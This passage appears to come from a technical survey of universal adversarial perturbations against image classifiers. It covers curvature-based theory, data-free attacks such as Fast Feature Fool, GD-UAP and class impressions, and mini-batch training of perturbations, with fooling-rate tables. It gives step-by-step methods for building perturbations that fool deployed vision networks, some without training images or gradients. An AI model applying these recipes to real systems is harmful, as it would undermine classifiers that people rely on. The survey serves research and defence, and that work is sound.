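A larger subspace dimension $m$ raises the bound in the flat theorem, because a random vector is less likely to line up with the normals. In the curved theorem, it lowers the bound, because a random vector is less likely to point directly away from the boundary. This holds only if the boundary has positive curvature throughout the larger subspace.

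An assumed curvature of 0.01 is a gentle bend, with a radius at least fifty times the distance from the image to the boundary. With this curvature, $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the first term is 21.5 and the second is 10, so the total is about 31.5. The flat theorem gives 82 for the same $m$ and $\delta$, with $\eta = 0$. A slight bend is therefore enough to lower the guarantee to roughly the length of the 2016 perturbation.

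The bound is very sensitive to κ, though. At a curvature of 0.001, it is 246. The 2017 analysis doesn't report κ for CaffeNet, so readers can't use it to check whether the theorem accounts for the 39 distances there. It does test whether the shared, positively curved subspace exists.

### The test on LeNet and CIFAR-10

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) first measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 validation images. The curvature was close to zero in the great majority of directions. Only a few directions had clearly positive or negative curvature, with a bias towards negative.

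The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues estimated them from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved along them near other images. The most curved directions look like small patches of stripes. A subspace of 200 such directions contained 64% of the length of an average DeepFool perturbation on LeNet and 60% on NiN. For random noise the figure was 25%, which matches the $\sqrt{200/3072}$, or about 25%, expected by chance for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. Noise inside the subspace changed many more labels than noise of the same size at right angles to it.

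For universal perturbations, only the positively curved directions count. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for these on LeNet as follows:

1. Take 100 training images and find the nearest boundary point for each.
2. At each point, compute the Hessian of $F$ and project it onto the directions that run along the boundary.
3. Average the 100 matrices.
4. Keep the $m$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions with the most positive curvature on average.

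On 1,000 validation images, the boundary had clearly positive average curvature along random directions from this subspace, as long as $m$ was small, so the directions generalise from 100 images to new ones.

They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary noise fools the network on most images. The vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images in this experiment. Random vectors from the subspace of normals, the choice that follows from the flat model, did noticeably worse.

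This is the best evidence for the curvature explanation, because once the subspace is known, almost any direction in it works without a search. The explanation also accounts for the variety of universal perturbations, since two random vectors from the subspace had a normalised inner product below 0.1, as did two patterns from the 2016 algorithm. Retraining a network on a handful of patterns would leave most of the subspace untouched.

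As further support, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took universal perturbations that the 2016 algorithm had computed for CaffeNet and LeNet, and plotted slices of the decision boundary along them. The boundary bent strongly towards the images in these slices, even though the algorithm does not use curvature, but was almost flat in slices along random directions.

The experiment doesn't test all of the theorem's assumptions. It measures curvature at a single boundary point, but the theorem requires the boundary to stay inside the curve all the way out to ρ, which may be tens of distances away. The theorem also involves second derivatives along the normal, which the projection in step 2 removes. The 85% is better evidence than the curvature measurements because it shows directly that the vectors work.

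### Overlap between two networks

The positively curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN partly overlap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared them by principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to that pair, and so on. If two subspaces are identical, all the angles are zero. The first few angles between the LeNet and NiN subspaces were very small, much smaller than those between two random subspaces.

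They also took a direction from CaffeNet's subspace and plotted slices of VGG-16's boundary along it. In most of the examples, that boundary had positive curvature too. This is a plausible reason why a pattern computed on one network often works on another, but the evidence is only a handful of plots from one pair of small networks.

### Measuring curvature in a network made of flat pieces

All of these measurements share a problem. Most of the networks in question use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network built from them is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. As Jetley and colleagues point out, the curvature of such a boundary is zero on every piece and undefined at every crease.

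In practice they and the 2017 studies measured curvature by finite differences. They computed the gradient at two nearby points and divided the change by the distance between them, which in effect measures a smooth approximation to the creased surface. This is reasonable because a perturbation much longer than that distance crosses many creases, and their combined effect is what matters. But the result depends on the distance chosen, and if both points are on the same flat piece, the measured curvature is zero.

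*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) instead describes the bend between two neighbouring pieces exactly, by the angle at which they meet. This needs no step size, but it gives a separate angle for every crease rather than the single average matrix that the subspace test requires.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided the problem by replacing the ReLUs with smooth units called ELUs, so that the second derivatives exist, and training the networks from scratch. This made little difference to accuracy. They studied two much larger networks for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70.

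They also object that the earlier formulas vary from paper to paper and come without a derivation. One uses the matrix $I - \nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$ to project onto the boundary, but this matrix is a projection only if the gradient has length 1, which it generally doesn't. The 2017 measurements are unaffected if the error is only in the write-up, but if it was also in the code, the reported curvatures are wrong by some amount. The 85% fooling rate holds either way, since the vectors fooled the network whatever formula produced them.

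The new measurements agree with the old ones on the main points. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined, and the average curvature near natural images was mostly negative. The negative average also settles a discrepancy in Fawzi and colleagues' paper, where the text describes the average as negative but the labels in one table make it positive.

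A negative average curvature is compatible with the theorem for curved boundaries, because the average is taken over thousands of directions and the theorem requires positive curvature only in a small subspace.

Paiton and colleagues also searched for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close to a given image. They stopped at 50 directions per image and reached that limit for all 100 images. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary curved more within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random ones. But they found each subspace for a single image and did not test whether different images share them, which is what matters for universal perturbations.

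For large networks the evidence is mostly indirect. Fawzi and colleagues found that computing all the curvatures on ImageNet took too much computation, so they estimated the average by sampling random directions. They used its sign to tell ordinary photographs from ones altered by DeepFool. With the best threshold, this worked more than 95% of the time on GoogLeNet, and it also worked on CaffeNet and VGG-19. So the bias towards negative curvature appears in ImageNet networks as well. The slices for CaffeNet and VGG-16 suggest that ImageNet networks also have positively curved directions. None of these studies repeats the full test, with random vectors from a positively curved subspace, on an ImageNet network or on anything as large as Paiton and colleagues' networks.

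### The same directions carry the accuracy

Jetley and colleagues asked what function the curved directions serve. They repeated the 2017 analysis one class at a time, using points on the boundary between a chosen class and the classes nearest to it. They then measured how the chosen class's logit changed as they moved images along the directions they found.

Moving an image either way along the most positively curved directions raised the logit of the chosen class, for nearly all images. In one example, NiN classified a picture of a deer as a "frog" whether a mild pattern of diamond stripes was added or subtracted. Moving along negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and moving along flat directions had almost no effect. The logit curves for different images had much the same shape, shifted up or down, so a network's response to one of these patterns hardly depends on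 what else is in the picture.

A pattern and its negative have the same effect, and Jetley and colleagues suggest that this is because contrast can go either way in natural images. A bird against a blue sky may be black or white, so a useful detector has to ignore the sign of the contrast. The handwritten digits of MNIST always have the same contrast, so networks trained on them may lack this symmetry.

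Jetley and colleagues then tested whether the networks need these directions for ordinary classification. They projected each image onto a subspace, discarding everything outside it, and measured the accuracy on what was left. With a fairly small number of the most curved directions per class, the networks often classified nearly as well as on the full images, but they did far worse with the same number of the flattest directions. The subspaces most useful for classification also contained the largest share of DeepFool perturbations, fast-gradient-sign perturbations and universal perturbations.

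This makes it unlikely that the shared directions are an accident of training that someone could easily remove. They are also not overfitting in the usual sense, because accuracy along the most curved directions was almost the same on training and test images.

Jetley and colleagues tested the effect of removing part of the input by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet test images and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet. Shrinking from 227 to 100 pixels on a side lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. It also lowered the fooling rate of DeepFool perturbations made for the original network from 100% to 41.7%. But making the perturbations ten times larger, still only about 1.5% of the image's norm, raised the rate back to 88.3%.

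They conclude that any gain in robustness from suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy. The later measurements fit this, but the loss can be modest. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, and their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 90.8%, against 95.3% for the ordinary one. When they applied the smallest adversarial perturbation they could find for each image, up to a Euclidean norm of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to zero for the ordinary network and to 65.4% for the adversarially trained one. These perturbations were computed separately for each image, so the figures don't directly measure resistance to universal ones.

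Jetley and colleagues' results also make the distinction between the two theorems less clear. For the ImageNet networks, they used the singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations, much like the matrix $N$ of 2016, instead of computing curvature. These vectors ordered the directions by usefulness in the same way as curvature had on the small networks. A network that responds strongly to a pattern tends to have both a steep slope and a strong bend along it, so the normals and the curvature may be two ways of finding much the same directions. Curvature also gives a reason why one sign of $v$ can work for images on which a flat boundary would require opposite signs.

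### Theory from 2022 to 2026

The geometric theorems assume a shared subspace and derive universal perturbations from it, but they don't explain why training should produce such a subspace. Later theory has made some progress on this question for very simple networks.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that training can produce a two-layer ReLU network that small perturbations fool, even when a robust network exists. The result covers only the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs and obtains a universal perturbation.

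In their setting, the data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster has a centre $\mu^{(j)}$ of length $\sqrt{d}$ and a label $y^{(j)}$ of +1 or −1, and the centres are nearly at right angles to one another. The network has two layers and any width, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps until the loss is low. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every network this can lead to is vulnerable to a perturbation in the same direction:

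$$z \propto \sum_{j=1}^{k} y^{(j)} \mu^{(j)}.$$

Subtracting $z$ from the inputs labelled +1 and adding it to those labelled −1 changes the network's output label on nearly all of them. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, the length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. For the same data, there is a robust network that takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$ to fool. The gap in robustness between this network and the trained one therefore grows with the number of clusters.

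The robust network has one unit per cluster. Each unit is active only near its own cluster, so perturbing an input can change the output only through that unit. Training instead produces a network that is sensitive near every input to the directions of all $k$ clusters at once. Small steps along all of these directions add up to a large change in the output, as many tiny pixel changes do in a linear classifier. *Feature Averaging* (2024) also studies two-layer networks on clustered data, and attributes their lack of robustness to gradient descent's tendency to average the features of different clusters.

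The formula for $z$ depends only on the data, so the same perturbation works on every network that training could produce. Frei and colleagues' theorem therefore also explains transfer, at least in this setting. But it relies on strong assumptions, namely that a linear classifier can separate the data, there are only two labels, and the networks have two layers.

The theorem also resembles the flat model more than the curved one, because its perturbation needs opposite signs for the two labels and its proof doesn't use curvature. It shows how training can create a shared direction, but it doesn't explain why LeNet's decision boundary bends towards the images along such a direction.

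It is also unclear how much of the vulnerability comes from training. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that per-image perturbations become easier to compute as image resolution rises, across several datasets and architectures. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel fell from 0.00067 at a resolution of 64 to 0.00004 at 400. The study does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real images or the way neural networks classify them.

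## Perturbations computed without any images, 2017 to 2019

If the shared directions are a property of the trained network, an attacker might be able to find them from the weights alone. That would matter in practice because people often publish a network's weights but keep the training images private. The 2016 algorithm can't work from the weights alone because it needs images.

An attacker without the training images could give the algorithm other images instead. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, using Places-205, a collection of scene photographs. The fooling rate was 73.1% on CaffeNet and 28.2% on GoogLeNet, compared with 93.3% and 78.9% using ImageNet photographs. A follow-up, *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018), replaced the photographs with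 random noise. The resulting pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6% of images, hardly more than the 10.3% for a random perturbation. An attacker without any images therefore needed a different objective.

### Fast Feature Fool

Fast Feature Fool feeds the perturbation $v$ to the network on its own, as if it were the image, and adjusts it until the network's layers respond as strongly as possible. It uses the convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input. Each filter gives a high output, or activation, wherever it detects its pattern. The loss is

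$$L(v) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{\ell}_i(v) \qquad \text{with} \quad \|v\|_\infty \le 10.$$

Here $\bar{\ell}_i(v)$ is the mean activation of layer $i$, and $K$ is the number of layers. No image or label appears in it.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum of logarithms, so a 10% rise in activation counts equally in every layer. If the loss added up the activations, the layers with the largest values would dominate it. Mopuri and colleagues found that the product gave stronger patterns.

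Over-firing the early layers disrupts the later ones because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Suppose an early filter responds to edges and a later one to edges arranged in a wheel. If the edge filter fires all over the image, the later filter receives false edges along with real ones and may detect a wheel that isn't there or miss one that is. These errors pass to the layers after it, which add more. In the 2018 follow-up's measurements on VGG-16, the relative change in activations grew steadily with depth.

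Later work suggests that attacks on deep networks should target the early layers. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, extended the approach and got their best results on ResNet-152 by maximising positive activations in only the first 30% of its convolutional layers. They argue that early filters detect generic patterns, while later ones are more specific to the network.

The optimisation starts from random values and clips every entry to ±10 after each gradient step. Many entries soon reach this limit, and clipping then cancels any further increase in their magnitude, so the method rescales the pattern to ±5 every 300 steps.

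Computing the perturbation without images takes 54 seconds on CaffeNet and about two minutes on GoogLeNet. The 2016 code took 66 minutes and nearly four hours, respectively, using 10,000 photographs and the same graphics card.

The method still uses some images. Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images, but only to choose which version of the pattern to save. For the follow-up, they took these from Pascal VOC, a different photograph collection from the one used to train the networks. An attacker with no images would have to rely on the loss to make this choice.

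### GD-UAP

The 2018 method, GD-UAP, keeps the idea and changes three things. The first is the measure of activation, which becomes the Euclidean norm:

$$L(v) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \|\ell_i(v)\|_2.$$

The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have a mean of 1, but their norms are 2 and 4. The norm therefore gives more weight to a few very strong activations. In a comparison that used real images and the same optimiser for both measures, using the norm instead of the mean raised the fooling rate from 72.7% to 77.8% on VGG-16, but only from 65.4% to 66.7% on ResNet-152.

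GD-UAP also rescales the pattern when it saturates, rather than on a fixed schedule. After each step, it computes the share of entries that have reached ±10. When that share has almost stopped growing, it halves the whole pattern, which keeps the pattern's structure but lets the gradients change it again. The old schedule could halve a pattern that still had room to improve, especially late in the run.

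The third change is optional, but it matters most. A pattern on its own has values between −10 and 10, but during the attack it is added to an image with values from 0 to 255. GD-UAP can imitate this by adding the pattern $v$ to Gaussian noise $d$ and maximising the activations for $d+v$. The noise has the same mean as the training data and a spread that puts 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. The attacker must know the mean and range of the data but needs no photographs.

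On VGG-16, this "range prior" raised GD-UAP's fooling rate from 45.5% to 63.1%. Without it, GD-UAP did slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool, which reached 47.1%, and the same was true on VGG-19. On these two networks, all of GD-UAP's improvement over Fast Feature Fool therefore comes from the noise.

With real training images instead of the noise, the same loss reached 77.8% on VGG-16, about the same as the 2016 algorithm. Most of the remaining gap on that network therefore came from the missing images rather than from the loss ignoring labels. On ResNet-152, the loss seems to be part of the problem, since it reached only 66.7% with real images, compared with 84.0% for the 2016 algorithm.

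A pattern computed on its own might not work when added faintly to a photograph, because the network is not linear and the pattern can change its output by a different amount in each case. Mopuri and colleagues compared the sizes of the two changes at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The sizes were clearly different, but they rose together as the optimisation went on, and the method needs only this correlation.

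They also measured how much the patterns changed the input to VGG-16's final layer. Relative to the original activations, the change was 87% for the pattern computed without the prior and 114% for the one computed with it, in line with the fooling rates. They reported a change of 0.06% for random noise, which is hard to believe because such a small change could hardly alter 8.6% of the labels.

### Class impressions

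Noise has the right range but contains no objects. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, replaced it with synthetic images drawn from the network itself. They start from random noise and change it by gradient steps to raise the logit of a chosen class $c$:

$$\text{CI}_c = \arg\max_x f_c(x).$$

The result is a "class impression". It contains natural-looking patterns typical of the class, scattered over the image in various orientations, but doesn't look like a photograph. The method maximises the class's logit rather than its probability because the probability can also rise when the other logits fall, without the image becoming any more typical of the class.

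While generating each impression, they apply small rotations, crops, noise, and changes of scale and colour so that the impression doesn't depend on exact pixel values. They stop each run at a random confidence between 55% and 99%, which gives a mix of easy and difficult images. Ten impressions for each of the 1,000 classes make 10,000 images, matching the number of photographs in the 2016 experiment.

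With these images they can attack the labels directly. They train a generator, a second network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation with entries between −10 and 10. Its main loss is

$$L = -\log\big(1 - p_c(x+v)\big),$$

where $c$ is the label the classifier gives to the impression $x$, and $p_c$ is the probability of that label once the generator's pattern $v$ has been added. Pushing the probability down from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 2.30 to 0.11. A second term rewards the generator when two of its patterns, added to the same impression, produce different outputs. This stops it from producing one strong pattern over and over.

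The generator's patterns fooled VGG-16 on 71.6% of inputs, more than eight points above GD-UAP with the range prior. But synthesising the images takes extra work, which grows with the number of classes.

### Uncertainty and texture

In 2019 Hong Liu, Ji and colleagues proposed Prior-Driven Uncertainty Approximation (PD-UA), which again targets the network's activations, but tries to make the network uncertain. As *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* explains, it combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty in the model, which PD-UA approximates by the number of credibly active neurons in each convolutional layer. It tries to activate as many of them as possible. To find which activations are credible, it runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

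Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. For this kind of uncertainty, PD-UA shapes the perturbation with a textured pattern as a prior, because convolutional networks tend to rely on texture.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists PD-UA at 53.1% on VGG-16, or 70.7% with GD-UAP's range prior. Once again, information about the data's range accounts for more of the gain than the new loss does.

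### Procedural noise

All these methods need the network's weights to compute gradients. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co et al., 2018) describes an attack that doesn't. It uses procedural noise, which computer graphics artists generate with short formulas to produce textures such as clouds, marble or wood. A formula has only a few settings, such as the scale of the texture, so an attacker can search over those instead of 150,528 pixel values.

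Co and colleagues searched for settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the classifier's outputs for the settings already tried to choose the next ones. This requires access to the outputs but not to gradients. Their black-box attacks fooled ImageNet classifiers on up to 98.3% of inputs, but they ran both universal and per-image attacks, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the rates for a single fixed pattern.

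Even the search may be unnecessary if the attacker can use a larger perturbation. Zhang and colleagues added a plain checkerboard to images, with a perturbation limit of about 25 instead of 10. Average accuracy over eight networks fell to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% for uniform noise with the same limit. Horizontal and vertical stripes lowered accuracy nearly as much as the checkerboard, so regular structure seems to matter much more than the size of the perturbation.

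### First-reported fooling rates

The table gives the fooling rates, in per cent, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a limit of 10. Each method's figures are the first reported for it, except PD-UA's, which come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison and were obtained without the range prior.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior | GD-UAP, range prior | Ask, Acquire and Attack | PD-UA | 2016 algorithm with images |
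|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.4 | – | 93.7 |
| CaffeNet | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 89.0 | – | 93.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 71.6 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 72.8 | 49.0 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-152 | – | 29.8 | 37.3 | 60.7 | 53.5 | 84.0 |

The best method without photographs came within 1.3 points of the 2016 algorithm on VGG-F, the shallowest network with the simplest structure, but fell 23 points short on ResNet-152, by far the deepest.

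Newer methods, many using jigsaw patterns or other substitute images, have since closed most of this gap. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, report fooling rates of 96.3% on VGG-16 and 85.7% on ResNet-152. But their method still maximises activations, which doesn't work well on every architecture. It fooled DeiT3, an image classifier that uses transformer layers instead of convolutional ones, on only 9.5% of images, even with full access to the weights.

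### Why later papers give other figures

Lee and colleagues' 2025 table lists GD-UAP at 90.0% on VGG-16 instead of the original 63.1%. The higher figure comes from the *TRM-UAP* paper, for which Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, with settings matched to their own method. The table uses the original figures for the other early methods, so GD-UAP appears to beat Ask, Acquire and Attack by 18 points on VGG-16. In the original figures, GD-UAP is more than eight points behind.

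Nobody has isolated the cause of the difference. In the rerun, the rate on VGG-19 rose from 64.7% to 87.3%, but the rate on GoogLeNet fell from 71.4% to 45.9%, so a more effective run of the method can't be the whole explanation. Different trained weights for the same architectures are a plausible cause. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained on Gaussian noise with another loss, getting 76.1% on VGG-16 and 48.7% on GoogLeNet.

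Some other discrepancies look like copying errors. Both 2018 papers list the 2016 algorithm's rates as 78.5% on GoogLeNet, 77.8% on VGG-16 and 80.8% on VGG-19. These match the 2016 figures for VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, in that order, so the columns have apparently shifted. The 2016 figures were also measured on the images used to compute the pattern, not on new ones. Mopuri and colleagues also list two rates for their own method on VGG-19, 72.8% and 69.5%. The lower one matches their result for the VGG-19 pattern on VGG-16.

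These slips change the figures by about three points at most. PD-UA's row in the 2023 and 2025 tables is more misleading, because the rates for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 include the range prior but the rate for GoogLeNet does not. The prior changes the VGG-16 rate by nearly 18 points.

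## Faster construction by gradient training, 2018 to 2026

An attacker who does have images can use them much more efficiently than the 2016 algorithm does. That algorithm is slow because each image that $v$ doesn't yet fool needs its own DeepFool run. It also has to handle images one at a time, because each run starts from the $v$ left by the previous image, whereas a graphics card could process dozens in parallel. When Shafahi and colleagues timed the published code on 5,000 images, ten passes took 9,856 seconds on Inception-V1 and 6,076 seconds on VGG-16.

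Their own method trains the perturbation on batches of images, much as one trains the weights of a network. It made the same ten passes in 482 and 953 seconds, and cut validation accuracy to 19.8% on Inception-V1 and 22.5% on VGG-16, compared with 40.7% and 36.0% for the 2016 algorithm. Two other methods that avoid the DeepFool runs had appeared shortly before.

### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

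The search by Khrulkov and Oseledets for the pattern that most disturbs a hidden layer relies on a linear approximation. For a small $v$, the change in the output of layer $i$ is roughly

$$\ell_i(x+v) - \ell_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,v.$$

The Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of rates at which each output of the layer changes with each pixel value. Over a small batch $B$ of images, they solve

$$\max_v \sum_{x \in B} \|J_i(x)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p = \varepsilon.$$

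The solution is the $(p,q)$-singular vector of the matrix $A$ formed by stacking the Jacobians for all images in the batch. When $p = q = 2$, this is the ordinary leading singular vector. They used $p = \infty$, to match the usual size limit, and $q = 10$, which gives most of the weight to the layer outputs that change most.

A power method finds the vector by repeated multiplication. For $p = \infty$, each round is

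$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\big(A^\top \psi(Av)\big), \qquad \psi(a) = \mathrm{sign}(a)\,|a|^{q-1}.$$

The product $Av$ gives the change in each layer output. The function ψ raises each change to the ninth power and keeps its sign, so the largest changes dominate. Multiplying by $A^\top$ then gives the direction to move each pixel value to enlarge those changes. The sign function keeps only that direction, so after scaling, almost every entry of the pattern is 10 or −10.

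For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, storing $A$ would take about 30 terabytes. The method never stores it, because software for training networks can compute the two products directly. A round took about 0.06 seconds per image, so 30 rounds on 32 images took roughly a minute.

The fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19 with 64 images came from the second pooling layer. The next three convolutional layers gave 33%, 50% and 52%. The best layers gave 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Lowering $q$ to 5 raised the rate on VGG-19 to about 63%, where it levelled off.

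The objective probably explains this ceiling, since it rewards a large change in a hidden layer whether or not the change affects the label. The last of those three convolutional layers has a singular value almost four times that of the pooling layer, yet its pattern fools fewer images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) builds on the construction to find sparse patterns, which leave most pixels unchanged.

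### Training a network to produce perturbations

Before *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* trained its generator on synthetic images, researchers had already trained such networks on real photographs. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the generator learns. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, feed it 100 random numbers and minimise

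$$\max\Big\{\log p_c(x+v) - \max_{j \neq c} \log p_j(x+v),\; -\kappa\Big\} + \alpha\|v\|_p,$$

where $c$ is the label the classifier gives to the unperturbed image. The difference of logarithms is positive as long as the classifier keeps that label, and negative once another class overtakes it. They set κ to 0, so an image stops contributing to this term as soon as its label changes. The last term keeps the pattern small.

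On new ImageNet images, the method outperforms the 2016 algorithm only for the maximum norm, although they write that it does so consistently. With a maximum-norm limit of 10, it raised the error rate on VGG-19 to 84.6%, against 82.3% for the 2016 algorithm. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000, the older algorithm produced a higher error rate on VGG-19 (88.6% against 86.0%) and a slightly higher one on Inception-V3.

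Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, wanted a generator that produces many different patterns for the same classifier. Their loss has the fooling and diversity terms that *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* later reused:

$$L = -\log\big(1 - p_c(x+v)\big) - d\big(p(x+v),\, p(x+v')\big).$$

In the diversity term, $v'$ is another of the generator's patterns, and $d$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors of class probabilities. The term is computed by giving every image in a batch its own pattern, then shuffling the patterns and running the same images again.

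The stated reason for the diversity term is that repeated runs of earlier methods give very similar patterns. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2016 result for GoogLeNet, where reordering the images gave patterns almost at right angles to one another.

NAG's fooling rate, averaged over 100 patterns, was 90.4% on GoogLeNet and 83.8% on VGG-19, compared with 78.9% and 77.8% for the 2016 algorithm. On VGG-16, NAG's rate was slightly lower than the 2016 algorithm's, at 77.6% against 78.3%. GAP, a similar method by Poursaeed and colleagues, reached 83.7% on VGG-16, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

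An attacker usually needs only one pattern, though. Hayes and Danezis also trained a generator on a single fixed input, so that it produced only one pattern. That pattern gave a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 an error rate of 66.1%, compared with 66.6% for the generator with varying inputs, so varying the input made little difference to the attack's strength. With a fixed input, the generator produces a single set of numbers, 150,528 of them for a 224 × 224 colour image, which the attacker could train directly.

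### Training the perturbation directly

Shafahi and colleagues did this by maximising the average loss over the training images:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i + v,\, y_i).$$

This is the ordinary training problem for a network with two changes. The weights stay fixed while $v$ varies, and the loss goes up instead of down. The usual algorithm for training networks therefore works here too:

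1. Start from $v = 0$ or from small random values.
2. Draw a random batch $B$ of images.
3. Add $v$ to each image and average the gradients of the loss with respect to $v$:

$$g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla_v L(x+v,\, y).$$

4. Take a small step that raises the loss, such as $v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
5. Project $v$ back to the size limit, and return to step 2 with a new batch.

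Each step needs one gradient per image, and the graphics card computes the whole batch at once. In the toy example for the 2016 algorithm, the push for a single point could undo all the progress on the others. Averaging avoids this because an image whose gradient points the other way only reduces the average a little.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8, plain gradient steps lowered accuracy to 42.6%, while sign steps lowered it to 13.8% and Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each entry, lowered it to 13.3%. Adding momentum to the plain steps worked equally well. Shafahi and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient methods provably converge if the step size shrinks over time, though not necessarily to the best possible pattern. This guarantee is for plain gradient steps and doesn't automatically apply to the sign steps they mostly used.

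### Keeping fooled images from dominating the loss

The standard training loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, so maximising its average can favour a pattern that fools the classifier on fewer images. For example, suppose pattern A fools the classifier on one image out of ten, with a loss of 30, and leaves the correct label at a probability of 0.99 on the other nine. Pattern B lowers that probability to 0.1 on all ten images, with another class ranked higher each time, so it fools the classifier on every image. The average loss is 3.01 for A and 2.30 for B, so maximising it would favour A.

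The gradients have the same problem. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$. This is close to −1 for an image the pattern already fools, but −0.01 for an image the network still classifies correctly with probability 0.99. The fooled image's gradient on this logit is therefore about a hundred times as large, although the attacker gains nothing more from that image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) calls this a "winner-takes-all tendency".

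Both that paper and Shafahi and colleagues solve it by capping the loss:

$$\hat{L} = \min\{L,\, \beta\}.$$

With β = 9, the value Shafahi and colleagues used, the averages in the example become 0.91 for A and 2.30 for B. An image whose loss exceeds 9 contributes no gradient. On Inception-V3, the capped loss gave a stronger attack than the uncapped one.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, clamp the logits instead. They minimise

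$$L = \max\Big\{f_y(x+v) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+v),\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

This is close to the first term of Hayes and Danezis's loss. The derivative with respect to $f_y$ is 1 until another class leads by κ, however confident the network is, and 0 after that. The clamped loss therefore ignores images that are already fooled by that margin and keeps a full gradient from confidently classified ones. The cap only removes the images with the highest losses and doesn't strengthen the weak gradients from confidently classified images.

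To send images to a chosen label $t$, they use the gap between the highest other logit and $f_t$ as the loss. A variant passes the gradient only through $f_t$, so that training steps don't go partly toward lowering other logits. With "sea lion" as the target, the variant raised the targeted fooling rate on VGG-16 from 80.3% to 82.8%, but lowered it on AlexNet from 57.6% to 49.4%.

Without a target, their patterns fool VGG-16 on 94.3% of validation images, compared with 78.3% for the 2016 algorithm. The rate also rises from 77.8% to 95.0% on VGG-19 and from 84.0% to 90.1% on ResNet-152. Most of this gain seems to come from mini-batch training rather than the particular loss. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* reports that the basic mini-batch method fools VGG-16 on 93.5% of images with capped cross-entropy and 93.6% with a logit loss.

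### Adding up gradients before taking the sign

The same paper proposes stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), which corrects a weakness of sign steps. A sign step discards the size of each gradient entry, so a tiny entry in one batch can cancel a huge one in the next. The paper's example has two successive gradients:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
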